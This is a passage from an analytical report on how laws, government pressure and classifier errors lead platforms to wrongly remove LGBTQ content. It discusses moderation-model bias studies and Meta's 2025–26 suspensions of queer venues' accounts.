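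Platforms already have reason to expect large bills over children's safety. Meta agreed to a $17.1 billion settlement with state attorneys general, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*. Florida has also sued TikTok, partly over "large amounts" of inappropriate content, as Law360's *Fla. AG Sues TikTok Over Minors' Access, 'Unsafe' Content* reports. If a company does not know which content a state will call inappropriate, keeping teenagers from seeing anything that looks sexual is a cheap precaution. Such a precaution can also hide LGBTQ posts, as Instagram's hiding of hashtags such as #lesbian shows, although no law is known to have caused that.

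Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 aims to reduce illegal content and protect children. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Platforms must treat a post as illegal if they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to use effective age checks.

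Pornhub's owner said in October 2025 that its British traffic had fallen by 77%. Some of the lost visitors were presumably children, but others were adults who used a VPN or went to sites without checks. Within a week of the July deadline, BBC Verify found that X and Reddit were restricting some posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza for users who had not proved their age. This is direct evidence that platforms restricted too much, but not of a particular effect on LGBTQ speech. A sex workers' union warned Ofcom of what could happen in Britain, sending Blunt and Wolf's full report as evidence. The Act's priority offences include inciting prostitution for gain.

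### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, helps people whose intimate images were shared without their consent, including fakes made with AI. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours, according to the federal consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026). The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation. Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, and the agency soon warned 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026).

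The National Law Review points out that the Act also protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. This keeps V close to zero. Suppose a lawful image is worth $1 to a platform, and the platform sees a one in 1,000 chance of a full penalty for wrongly refusing a request. L is then about $53 and the cut-off about 2%, so the platform would remove an image even if it thought the request was 97% likely to be false.

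Whoever requests removal must sign the request and state a good-faith belief that the image was shared without consent. But the Act sets no penalty of its own for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no right of reply. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to criminalise such image abuse, warned before the Act passed that people could misuse the removal procedure. For example, someone hostile to a gay adult performer could report images the performer had published willingly.

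That risk is still a prediction. The benefit is mostly a prediction too, because the duty is only months old and published figures on how many victims got images removed faster are lacking. However, the benefit seems more likely here than under FOSTA, because the Act requires platforms to do what victims ask for. Over-removal should also be narrower, because it can affect only reported images and their copies.

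### Informal pressure

Informal government pressure, or jawboning, consists of requests or threats by officials that are not legally binding. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how European regulators told technology companies to act "voluntarily" against extremism and hate speech or face harsher laws. In the model, the officials raise L by making a future law look more likely.

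Under American law, an official may criticise a platform and ask it to change its rules, and the platform may agree. An official who threatens to use state power against the company in order to suppress speech violates the First Amendment. In the leading case, from 1963, a Rhode Island commission on youth morality had sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though the commission could not ban a book itself.

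The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in May 2024. Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be coercion if true. They considered her wording and tone, whether she had power over Lloyd's, whether Lloyd's took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. But a federal appeals court ruled in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

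In 2015, Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop handling payments for Backpage's adult ads. Both did so within days. Dart had no authority over the card companies. An appeals court found that he had threatened them with legal trouble and ordered him to stop.

### Why users can seldom prove it

Backpage could point to a letter and an almost immediate response, but most users have no such evidence. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided in June 2024, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. Officials had sent the platforms many emails, some of them angry, but the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that none of the plaintiffs had shown enough of a connection between the officials' actions and their own injuries to bring the case.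 It therefore never decided whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had restricted some before the officials contacted them. Because the plaintiffs wanted a court order against future pressure, they also had to show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought one plaintiff had shown enough, and warned that officials who applied pressure subtly could now get away with it.

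Automation makes it harder to prove that government pressure caused a particular removal. Suppose officials persuade a platform to lower the score at which its software removes posts, and daily removals rise from 1,000 to 1,200. The pressure caused 200 of those removals. A user who knows only that the platform removed her post that day can show a one in six chance that it was among the 200, but civil courts usually require her to show that this is more likely than not. The platform could check by looking up her post's score, but she cannot see the score, and the company has little reason to disclose that it gave in to officials.

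Language models may make the government's role in removals even harder to see. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025) describes talks in which participants raised the possibility that governments will supply standards for companies to build into their moderation tools. An official's definition of "sexualised" content could then affect millions of posts, even if no official had asked about any of them.

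Officials sometimes disclose their own role in a removal. In October 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, at her department's demand. Companies can also resist, as X did when the Australian regulator first asked informally about the post on Teddy Cook. Cases like these are known because someone publicised them or a court examined them, so they show little about how often quiet requests succeed or concern LGBTQ content.

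### Whether laws should require automation

Civil liberties groups argue that no law should require platforms to moderate automatically. Software still handles context poorly, and a legal duty would keep a company from switching it off where it performs badly. The Global Network Initiative notes that many laws mention free expression but direct their enforcement at platforms that remove too little. A company can therefore satisfy the regulator with a filter that removes too much.

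Victims of abuse have a strong argument for automated removal. A stolen intimate picture can spread to hundreds of accounts in a day, and no team of reviewers can find every copy. Without software, the victim has to search for the picture and report it again and again. Leaving all this to human review might protect other people's speech but harm the victim, and women and LGBTQ people who leave a platform because of such abuse can no longer speak there either.

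The two positions conflict less when matching known images is separated from searching for new ones. Matching a picture that a victim has already identified doesn't require deciding what counts as sexual, but searching everyone's posts for new "harmful" material does. The case for compulsory automation is therefore reasonable for matching and weak for searching. The Take It Down Act stays close to matching, since it covers known identical copies, and the FTC only advises companies to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, according to a second National Law Review article.

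Even matching depends on the original request being honest, because platforms would apply a false request to every copy. A legislature could keep the 48-hour deadline and also raise V by penalising false requests or charging platforms for mistakes. *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (Husovec, 2019) cites early experimental evidence that platforms remove lawful content less often when an outside dispute body can charge them a small fee for each wrongful removal.

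## Wrongful removal and the errors of classifiers

Platforms also remove innocent posts when no law or official gives them a reason to be cautious, because their systems make mistakes. People use the word "mistake" for at least three problems: a misapplied rule, an unjust rule and a disputed rule.

A platform misapplies a rule when it removes something the rule allows. Meta lets people use slurs about themselves, but it took down a drag performance video whose caption called the performer a "faggy martyr". Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) reports that Meta restored the post and admitted the error once the Oversight Board raised the case.

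An unjust rule causes wrongful removals even when the software works perfectly. If a rule bans "female nipples" and a classifier finds every one, the classifier has made no technical error, but someone who thinks the rule discriminates will still object to every removal.

A disputed rule is one that reasonable people read differently. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing one of three slurs, aimed at gay people, Black people or women. They asked 21 members of those communities to judge posts containing a slur for their own group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement never exceeded 0.33 on any question. It was 0.17 on whether software should report the anti-gay slur as hate speech if a member of the group had written the post. The annotators were few and came from networks of AI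 researchers, so they do not represent their communities. But if even they disagree this much, many posts have no single correct label for a classifier to learn.

### What an overall error rate hides

Misapplied rules are the easiest of these problems to count, but the totals can mislead. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, a classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts will remove 9,000 violations and 9,900 permitted posts. More than half of its removals are wrong because the false-positive rate, though low, applies to 990,000 permitted posts.

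Now suppose drag performers wrote 10,000 of those posts. They break the rule as often as everyone else, but the classifier flags 5% of their innocent posts.

| | All posts | Posts by drag performers |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations removed | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Innocent posts removed | 9,900 of 990,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Share of removals that are correct | 48% | 15% |
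| Share of all posts handled correctly | 98.9% | 95.0% |

An engineer who looked only at the first column would not notice the problem. If the company lowered the false-positive rate for drag performers to that of everyone else, the overall rate would fall only from 1% to 0.96%.

The same thing can happen on a platform whose removals are much more accurate overall. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the number of innocent posts removed to 890 while the classifier still catches 9,000 violations. About 91% of removals are then correct, close to what Meta reports for Facebook. If drag performers still face five times the overall false-positive rate, the platform removes about 45 of their innocent posts along with 90 violations, so one in three removals of their posts is wrong.

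The general formula is useful for reading published figures. If v is the share of posts that break the rule, c the share of violations the classifier catches and f its false-positive rate, then the share of removals that are correct is

vc / (vc + (1 − v)f).

The share of removals that are correct can be low for a group even if the software wrongly removes innocent posts at the same rate for everyone. If drag performers had the ordinary 1% false-positive rate but broke the rule only a fifth as often as other users, removals of their posts would also be correct just 15% of the time. A researcher therefore has to compare false-positive rates to show that a classifier treats a group's speech differently.

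### Identity words

One cause of unequal error rates is that words such as "gay" often appear in abuse. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) examined HateXplain, a widely used collection of posts that people have labelled as hateful or not. Of the sentences that contained a neutral word for a marginalised group, 85% were labelled hateful. A classifier trained on such data could get 85% of these sentences right by flagging them all, without learning anything about what they mean.

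In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues ran about five million queries on five commercial moderation services: those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Perspective, a free tool from a Google sister company that scores text for toxicity. In one experiment, they changed only the identity word in a sentence, such as "straight" to "gay", and compared the scores. In a neutral sentence, this change should make no difference. Yet words for LGBTQ people raised the hate score in every service and every sample, and more strongly than words for any other group. The average rise for "gay" was 0.24, which would take a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, above a threshold of 0.50.

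The services also made many mistakes overall. Each service wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts, and Google's flagged 77%. A platform would see different rates on an ordinary day, because half of the test posts were hateful and the harmless ones were often hard cases. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the false positives and thought that between 2% and 13%, depending on the service, were hateful after all.

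The reliance on identity words also leaves LGBTQ people less protected. In a test set made up largely of hateful sentences without slurs and similar harmless ones, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five services were weak at detecting veiled abuse, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

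### Friendly insults and reclaimed slurs

Software that responds mainly to words does especially badly when a community uses hostile words in a friendly way. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, studied "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people exchange partly to cope with hostility. They ran tweets by 80 former contestants on RuPaul's Drag Race through Perspective and compared the toxicity scores with those of prominent white nationalists and Donald Trump. The drag queens' average scores ranged from about 17% to 38%, and the white nationalists' from about 21% to 29%.

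The software rated some drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists, but the two groups' ranges overlap. Later writers often leave out this qualification. The number of tweets that would have crossed a platform's threshold also cannot be determined from an average score. The result does establish that Perspective could not reliably separate affectionate rudeness from the speech of people who campaign against minorities.

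Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) reported a more controlled test in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They chose tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet used a slur in a way that seemed friendly or neutral, but an existing classifier rated it as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled each blank with eight different slurs in turn. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each sentence would be harmful if a member of the targeted group had written it, and if an outsider had.

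The annotators considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful if a member of the group wrote them, and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did.

Dorn and colleagues then tested Perspective, another toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and three language models of the time: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. When they treated the sentences as written by group members, only 18% of those that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmful. Flagging every sentence would have done almost as well, since 15.5% of all the sentences were harmful. GPT-3.5 flagged roughly four in five of the harmless sentences.

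Telling the language models that a member of the group had written the post helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more, raising the share of flags that were correct to 31% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for LLaMA 2. The models also missed clues in the text. In a sentence about how "some of us" are bad at coding, for example, "us" marks the author as a member of the group. The share of flags that were correct was even lower for such sentences, partly because very few of them were harmful.

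The templates came from tweets that one classifier had already misclassified, so the experiment measures performance on hard cases. It does not measure how often the models would wrongly flag an average post by a non-binary person. But an exception for reclaimed slurs is useful only if it works on these hard cases.

The problem extends beyond slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two other toxicity classifiers on queer slang. Both rated examples with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic, but sometimes scored other slang just as high. One likely reason is that some of these terms contain a word that is a sexist insult in ordinary English but high praise in drag culture.

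### Who labels the examples

Classifiers learn from human labels, so it matters who the labellers are. An outsider may mark a post as hateful because it contains a slur, even though a member of the community would see it as a joke between friends.

Chance and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted it reported, first if a member of the targeted group had written it and then if an outsider had. For posts with the anti-Black slur, the average gap was 0.42 with a Black author and 0.14 with an outsider, so Perspective scored these posts much as the annotators would have if outsiders had written all of them. For posts with the anti-gay slur, the gaps were 0.31 and 0.30. Perspective matched gay and queer annotators poorly in both cases, so scoring every post as if an outsider had written it does not explain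 the mismatch.

Perspective also made simpler mistakes, such as giving a high score to a post that used the same anti-gay slur to mean a cigarette, as British speakers commonly do.

Hiring labellers from the community would correct misreadings like these but would not settle every case, because community members often disagree. They may agree more when the instructions are precise. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a detailed definition of harm, and agreement reached 0.76, compared with 0.33 on a similar scale in the other study. The two studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, some apparent disagreement about a community's values may come from the vagueness of the question, which a company can fix by writing a better rule.

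### Bodies and gendered norms

The main difficulty with photographs is that many people see a woman's body as sexual where they would see a man's as ordinary. In February 2023 the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann reported in The Guardian on their tests of image classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's classifier was 82% confident that a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a breast examination was explicitly sexual, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity".

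Mauro also tested Microsoft's classifier on photographs of himself. It scored him below 22% for raciness when he was shirtless and 97% when he wore a bra, although the bra covered more of his body. The classifier had apparently learned to treat women's clothing as a sign of sexual content. A test on one man cannot provide an error rate, but it suggests that the classifier may also misjudge photographs of drag performers and transgender people, which often combine bodies and clothes that appeared separately in the training data.

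Language models may have learned similar norms. In *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, Balestri (2024) sent the model each sexual request 30 times. It answered a request about licking a male nipple 26 times and one about a female nipple twice. This measured what the model would write, not how it would judge a user's photograph. Norms about nudity may not fully explain the difference, because the model also answered 24 of 30 requests about killing a man and none about killing a woman. It may have been more cautious whenever a request involved doing something to a woman.

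There is much less evidence on nudity classifiers than on text classifiers. *Queering the Audits* (2026) records workshop participants' concern that moderation systems have built-in assumptions about which bodies are acceptable. That concern is plausible but unmeasured, because no study has tested nudity classifiers on a large set of photographs of transgender and other people, matched for how much skin they show.

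### Whether newer models reduce the gap

Unlike older classifiers, language models let a company write its rule, including any exceptions, into the prompt and change it without retraining. In principle, a sentence saying that reclaimed slurs are allowed could correct for years of biased labels.

Chance and Chang (2026) tested this in *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit published in November. They gave the 300 posts from the earlier study to four general language models and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective as a comparison. They first asked for judgments with only a brief task description, then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use where a system allowed it.

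Agreement with the community's majority view ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool did better, and only with the added definitions. Another moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so the result is a reason not to use it on social media but doesn't fairly test how well it does its original job.

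The definitions improved four systems and made two worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved partly because it became more lenient overall. When Chance and Chang gave it a definition that allowed reclaimed language, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so more abuse would stay up along with more innocent posts. Two of the moderation systems could not take the definitions, so a platform that had bought one could not have corrected it this way.

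These results probably understate what current models can do, because GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024 and much stronger models have replaced them. The standard of comparison was also unreliable. If community members agree only weakly among themselves, no system can agree strongly with their majority vote.

A test of more recent models is more encouraging. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) asked four models to define queer slang from real sentences and checked a sample of the answers by hand. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined 70% of 50 items correctly. When the prompt included the sentence and explained that the term was queer slang, it got all 50 right. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, got 90% right and the rest partly right.

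Ignorance of the vocabulary is therefore no longer a good excuse for removing such posts, at least in English. But defining a word is easier than deciding whether to delete a post, and Denitto and Savoldi left out hostile or ambiguous sentences, which are the ones moderators find difficult. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with queer speech than the classifiers of 2021, but there is no good published measurement of how much of the gap between groups remains, and Meta's overall figures for its newest systems do not provide one.

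### A Brazilian post about grandmothers

A case from Instagram shows how a platform can misapply an exception in its own rules. In September 2025 a Brazilian user published a carousel of nine images honouring the love stories of older lesbians, whom she called "grandmothers". One image explained that people usually describe such couples as very close friends, even when the women lived together for decades. The carousel criticised this habit for erasing lesbians from history.

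Two of the other images contained "sapatão", a Brazilian word for lesbians that Meta lists as a slur. Meta removed the image about close friendships under its hateful conduct rule. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, explaining that lesbians like her use the word to reclaim it and that the post was about "community, pride, and respect".

Meta's rule allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, as long as the intention is clear. According to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, Meta reversed its decision after the Board brought the case to its attention. The company said that the image it had removed contained no slur and that the carousel as a whole used the word positively. The Board published its decision on 28 April 2026 (Meta, *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, 2026).

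Meta had thus made two mistakes. It overlooked the exception for reclaimed words, and it removed an image for a word that appeared elsewhere. The Board did not report whether software or a reviewer made the decision, or why that image was removed. In an earlier case about a poem in Argentina, however, it had found that Meta's review system did not show moderators the full carousel. Even a reviewer who knew Brazilian slang perfectly could misjudge a post when using that system.

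The Board had seen the same failure in 2022, when it overturned the removal of an Instagram carousel about Arabic words used against effeminate men, posted by an account devoted to queer stories. In its *Slurs in Positive Context*, Meta admits to five more wrongful removals, including that of a video from India that reclaimed a slur against Dalits, people at the bottom of the caste system. These cases show that the error keeps happening across languages, but not how often, because the Board chooses which appeals to hear.

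Meta could supply the missing figure. In September 2024 the Oversight Board asked it to publish the results of its internal accuracy checks on hate speech, in a form that allowed comparison between languages. Meta first agreed to share global accuracy data with the Board in confidence. It later postponed the assessment, saying it was changing its enforcement to rely more on user reports. The Board had still received no data when it decided the Brazilian case.

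### Whether better AI can solve the problem

Optimists argue that wrongful removal is mostly a problem of weak software, and that the software is improving quickly. The legal scholar Rachel Griffin, quoted by EFF, took the opposing view in 2023, writing that perfectly accurate moderation is "not only technically out of reach but intrinsically impossible".

The optimists are largely right about misapplied rules. A system that understood Portuguese and looked at all nine images should have left the Brazilian post alone. In the earlier example, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would spare 8,910 of the 9,900 innocent posts. But better software would not necessarily spread the remaining mistakes more evenly. If the rate for drag performers fell by the same proportion, from 5% to 0.5%, they would still lose innocent posts five times as often as the average user.

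Griffin's side has a stronger argument where the text alone does not show whether a post is an attack. Dorn's annotators judged the same sentences very differently depending on who had written them. Suppose 100 people post an identical sentence, 80 of them gay people joking with friends and 20 of them outsiders attacking someone. A system that sees only the sentence has to treat all 100 posts alike. It can either leave up 20 attacks or remove 80 jokes, so it will make at least 20 mistakes however intelligent it is.

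More context could help classifiers recognise reclaimed slurs. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, a research competition on detecting them in Italian, Spanish and English, included a task in which systems could also read users' biographies. A biography that mentions a boyfriend may be enough to show that a man is joking about himself. But many people do not disclose their sexuality, and a platform that tried to infer it would create a record that could endanger them in a country such as Russia. Hostile users could also put a rainbow flag in their biographies to get past the filter.

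Disputed rules are harder still. Even if a model accurately predicted that 60% of gay readers would want a certain joke removed, the company would have to decide whether 60% is enough and whether gay readers' views should count for more than other people's. Better predictions would only inform that decision.

Greater accuracy can do harm when the rule being enforced is unjust. Some people's photographs now stay up despite a ban on female nipples because the classifier misses them, and a more accurate classifier would detect them.

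Neither software nor human reviewers can moderate perfectly. Human reviewers removed both posts by the couple who raised money for top surgery. The impossibility of perfection is therefore a weak argument against improving the software, but it is a better argument against removing posts automatically when the decision depends on who is speaking. Chance and Chang recommend sending such cases to people and involving the affected communities in writing the rules. This would cost more and take longer, and it would help only if the reviewers knew the language and could see the whole post.

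## Whether enforcement discriminates against LGBTQ people

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Meta suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to gay bars, drag venues, queer magazines and performers in at least five countries, and later restored many of them. Campaigners say the company discriminates, while Meta says it applies the same rules to everyone. Both could be right, because a rule that applies to everyone can still affect some groups more than others.

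Enforcement can discriminate by intent or by effect. Meta would discriminate intentionally if someone at the company chose a rule or a setting because it would burden LGBTQ people. The best evidence would be a witness or a document, such as TikTok's leaked instructions about gay couples. A rule or system that does not name a group has a disparate impact if it burdens that group more heavily than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. Alternatively, Meta may make mistakes equally often with everyone, but newspapers may be more likely to report a famous gay bar's suspension than a plumber's.

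### What would show a disparate impact

A count of suspended gay bars can't by itself show discrimination. For both gay bars and similar venues, a researcher needs the number of accounts Meta wrongly suspended and the number it could have suspended. The researcher then needs to check whether the two groups post similar things. The figures in this table are invented.

| Wrongful suspensions | Gay bars | Other bars |
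|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 35 of 2,000 (1.75%) | 300 of 50,000 (0.6%) |
| Accounts that post shirtless dancers | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Accounts that do not | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 240 of 48,000 (0.5%) |

Gay bars in this example lose their accounts about three times as often as other bars, which is a disparate impact. But bars that post shirtless dancers lose their accounts at the same rate whoever their customers are. The disparity arises because the system makes more mistakes with such pictures and gay bars post more of them. The argument would then be about whether Meta could catch as many real violations with less harm to these bars. If 90 of the 1,000 gay bars in the second row had lost their accounts, their rate would be 9%, compared with 3% for the other bars in that row, and pictures of dancers could not explain the difference.

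Whether a comparison detects discrimination also depends on which features are matched. Bare skin is relevant to a rule against nudity, but a wig and heavy make-up are not. Comparing drag photographs only with other drag photographs would not show that a classifier treats drag itself as sexual.

Only Meta has the records to fill in such a table completely. Outsiders could fill in part of it by listing bars from a business directory and checking each week which of their accounts had disappeared, though they would not learn why.

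### The suspensions in order

On 11 December 2025, the Guardian reported a first wave of enforcement in which Meta had removed or restricted dozens of accounts belonging to abortion providers, queer groups and reproductive health organisations over the preceding weeks. Repro Uncensored (2025), the campaign group that had tracked the cases, republished the article. Queerguru's *Meta shuts down global accounts linked to abortion advice and queer content* reports that Meta denied censorship was increasing and called claims of enforcement based on "group affiliation or advocacy" baseless. Meta also said that more than half of the accounts Repro Uncensored had highlighted were back. Attitude, a British gay magazine, reports that a Meta employee privately warned one organisation to expect more bans and suggested it start a mailing list.

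A second wave followed in the Netherlands in the spring of 2026. According to Instinct Magazine's *Meta’s Silencing Queer Spaces*, it affected The Queer Agenda and other Amsterdam organisations, some of which received only a general notice about guidelines and others no explanation. On 29 April Meta suspended BUTT, a magazine about queer culture, for violating "account integrity", which concerns fake or misleading identities. GCN's *Meta faces backlash over increased censorship of LGBTQ+ content* (2026) notes that BUTT had built its readership over many years. A Dutch coalition sent Meta a formal legal demand in May, and most of its members' accounts have since returned.

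The Berlin party series Gegen lost its account several times in 2025. According to Gegen Berlin's *Global queer nightlife collectives accuse Meta of suspending accounts without cause*, Meta cited "human exploitation", its category for trafficking and forced labour. Several other Berlin clubs lost their Instagram pages in the spring of 2026 and said Meta had given no reason. In May, the journalist Fran Soza Martínez lost two accounts, one for a podcast on queer and migrant life and one for an equipment rental for queer artists. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that the cause was a suspended Facebook account linked to both. When he clicked the link to appeal, he got a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any.

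The same month, Meta suspended at least five prominent queer accounts in Brazil, including the news site GayBlogBR. Together they had more than 1.7 million followers. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) reports that the company restored several of them after the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo contacted it.

San Francisco's best-known case is the Stud, a historic queer bar that lost its Instagram page in July, just before a lucrative street fair. The bar said hostile users had flagged old posts as "human trafficking". Meta restored the page the same evening, after criticism from state and local politicians, according to Mission Local. It had rejected the bar's first appeal (Metro Weekly, 2026). Another bar, Powerhouse, lost its Facebook and Instagram accounts on 27 August (Maxwell, 2026, *Meta Suspends Another Queer SF Venue’s Accounts Amid Growing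 Censorship Concerns*). In September the nightclub Beaux lost its third Instagram account (Barmann, 2026, *Castro Nightclub Beaux Calls on Meta to Stop Shutting Down Its Instagram*). Some of the neighbourhood pages described in *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta’s moderation machine* (Jimenez Larios, 2026) returned within a day, while others never did.

In Los Angeles, Club Cobra's page disappeared on New Year's Day, and the page of Club Chico, which has the same owner, disappeared in May. By June, Meta had also suspended the accounts of about a dozen of the clubs' staff and promoters. The clubs' pages returned in September after the Los Angeles Times asked about them, but Meta did not tell the newspaper why it had suspended the pages. Catch One, founded as the city's first nightclub for Black lesbians, recovered its Facebook page that month after a state legislator contacted Meta.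 Wells writes that Catch One's owner estimated ticket sales had fallen by as much as 80% while the page was down.

For months, Meta marked posts by two gay bars in Austin, Texas, Oilcan Harry's and Rain on 4th, as inappropriate for minors. Rain on 4th then lost its account in early October. The bars' president, Scott Neal, said that both regularly posted pictures of scantily clad dancers, but that Meta flagged drag queens more than anything else. His comments appear in Binkowski (2026), *Meta Doing Censorship To Thrill The MAGA Wingnuts, Again*, a partisan commentary that quotes the news site Chron.

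Meta suspended the Instagram account of the nightclub Anthem Orlando on 20 October, two days after the city's Pride weekend. The notice cited the Community Standards without naming a post or a policy, according to The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026). A replacement account was also taken down. In November, GLAAD, the activist group All Out and Repro Uncensored launched a petition asking Meta to stop the suspensions and restore the accounts. GLAAD's spokesperson said that restoring accounts afterwards did not solve what Meta "clearly knows is a systemic issue", as quoted in The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026).

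The restorations are good evidence that many of these suspensions were mistakes, though Meta might have restored a few to end bad publicity. It is hard to estimate from them how often mistakes happen, because reporters and politicians rarely intervene for accounts with few followers. In EFF's survey about abortion-related posts, people without a direct or indirect contact at Meta also seemed much less likely to recover their content or account (Alajaji 2025).

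### Repro Uncensored's counts

Most of the totals in the press come from Repro Uncensored, a group that supports and campaigns for people who lose accounts. It recorded 81 removals and severe restrictions in 2024 and 210 in 2025. *Meta’s crackdown on Australian LGBTQ+ accounts*, in Women’s Agenda, reports that the group has documented dozens of cases in Australia and that its founder, Martha Dimitratou, believes these are only a fraction of the real number. *Meta has a Censorship Problem*, in Assigned Media, reports that the group counted more than 50 suspended LGBTQ+ accounts in one week of November 2026.

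The group collects cases through an online form. It counts each account on each platform separately, so if three accounts each lose access to Instagram, Facebook and Threads, the total rises by nine. This is a reasonable way to count restrictions, but readers may mistake the total for the number of people or organisations affected.

The cases also vary widely. Repro Uncensored's *Instagram and Facebook Censor 70+ Queer, Reproductive Health, and Creative Accounts* (2026) covers about a month in the spring and names about 50 accounts, including those of gay clubs, sexual health educators and artists. Club Church appears twice because its backup account is listed separately. Repro Uncensored reports elsewhere that hackers took over another listed account, @acceptandproceed, and posted a ransom message. Meta may have failed that user by not helping, but its classifiers did not cause the loss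 of the account.

Even if every entry on the list were verified, it could not be used to calculate a rate, because it omits the LGBTQ accounts that Meta took no action against. Nobody collects the same information about other accounts for comparison, such as those of sports bars or wedding photographers. The increase over time may also reflect more reporting rather than more suspensions. If Meta wrongly suspended 1,000 LGBTQ accounts every year, and 8% of the owners filled in the form in the first year and 21% in the second, the count would rise from 80 to 210 with no change in suspensions. The true number could also be far higher than the count, since many people who lose an account never report it.

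The reports establish that Meta has repeatedly suspended real, long-standing LGBTQ organisations, often without a usable explanation. Whether coincidence could explain so many cases depends on how often Meta wrongly suspends similar businesses. In a hypothetical city, three of 30 gay bars wrongly lose their accounts in a year. If every business faced a one in 1,000 risk of wrongful suspension that year, and each suspension were independent of the others, the chance of three or more bars losing their accounts would be about four in a million. If nightlife venues of all kinds faced a 5% risk, the chance would be about 19%.

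Nobody has published the real rate. The independence assumption is also doubtful because one mistake can spread to several accounts. In addition, people notice a cluster only after it has happened somewhere. The San Francisco cases therefore make it unlikely that gay bars face only a tiny background risk, but they do not show that gay bars face a higher risk than other nightclubs.

### The No Kings account

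For comparison, Meta's systems made a mistake unrelated to sexuality on 17 October 2026, during nationwide protests against President Trump. They took the Instagram account of the organisers, the No Kings coalition, offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m.

Meta apologised and gave two explanations. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, first said that No Kings had triggered automated systems, which can happen when an account posts, shares or comments very often. The organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Stone then said that security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in sudden bursts. Legum (2026) notes in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the two explanations differ, since the first concerns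 publishing posts and the second concerns reading them.

The case shows that Meta can wrongly suspend a large, legitimate organisation for reasons unrelated to nudity or slurs, so a gay bar's suspension is not by itself a sign that software misread gay content. Meta's first explanation of a suspension can also be wrong, so a label such as "account integrity" may not describe what happened. Meta traced the technical trigger in this case within about two days. It could presumably do the same for the Los Angeles clubs, some of which were offline for months, but it gave them no cause.

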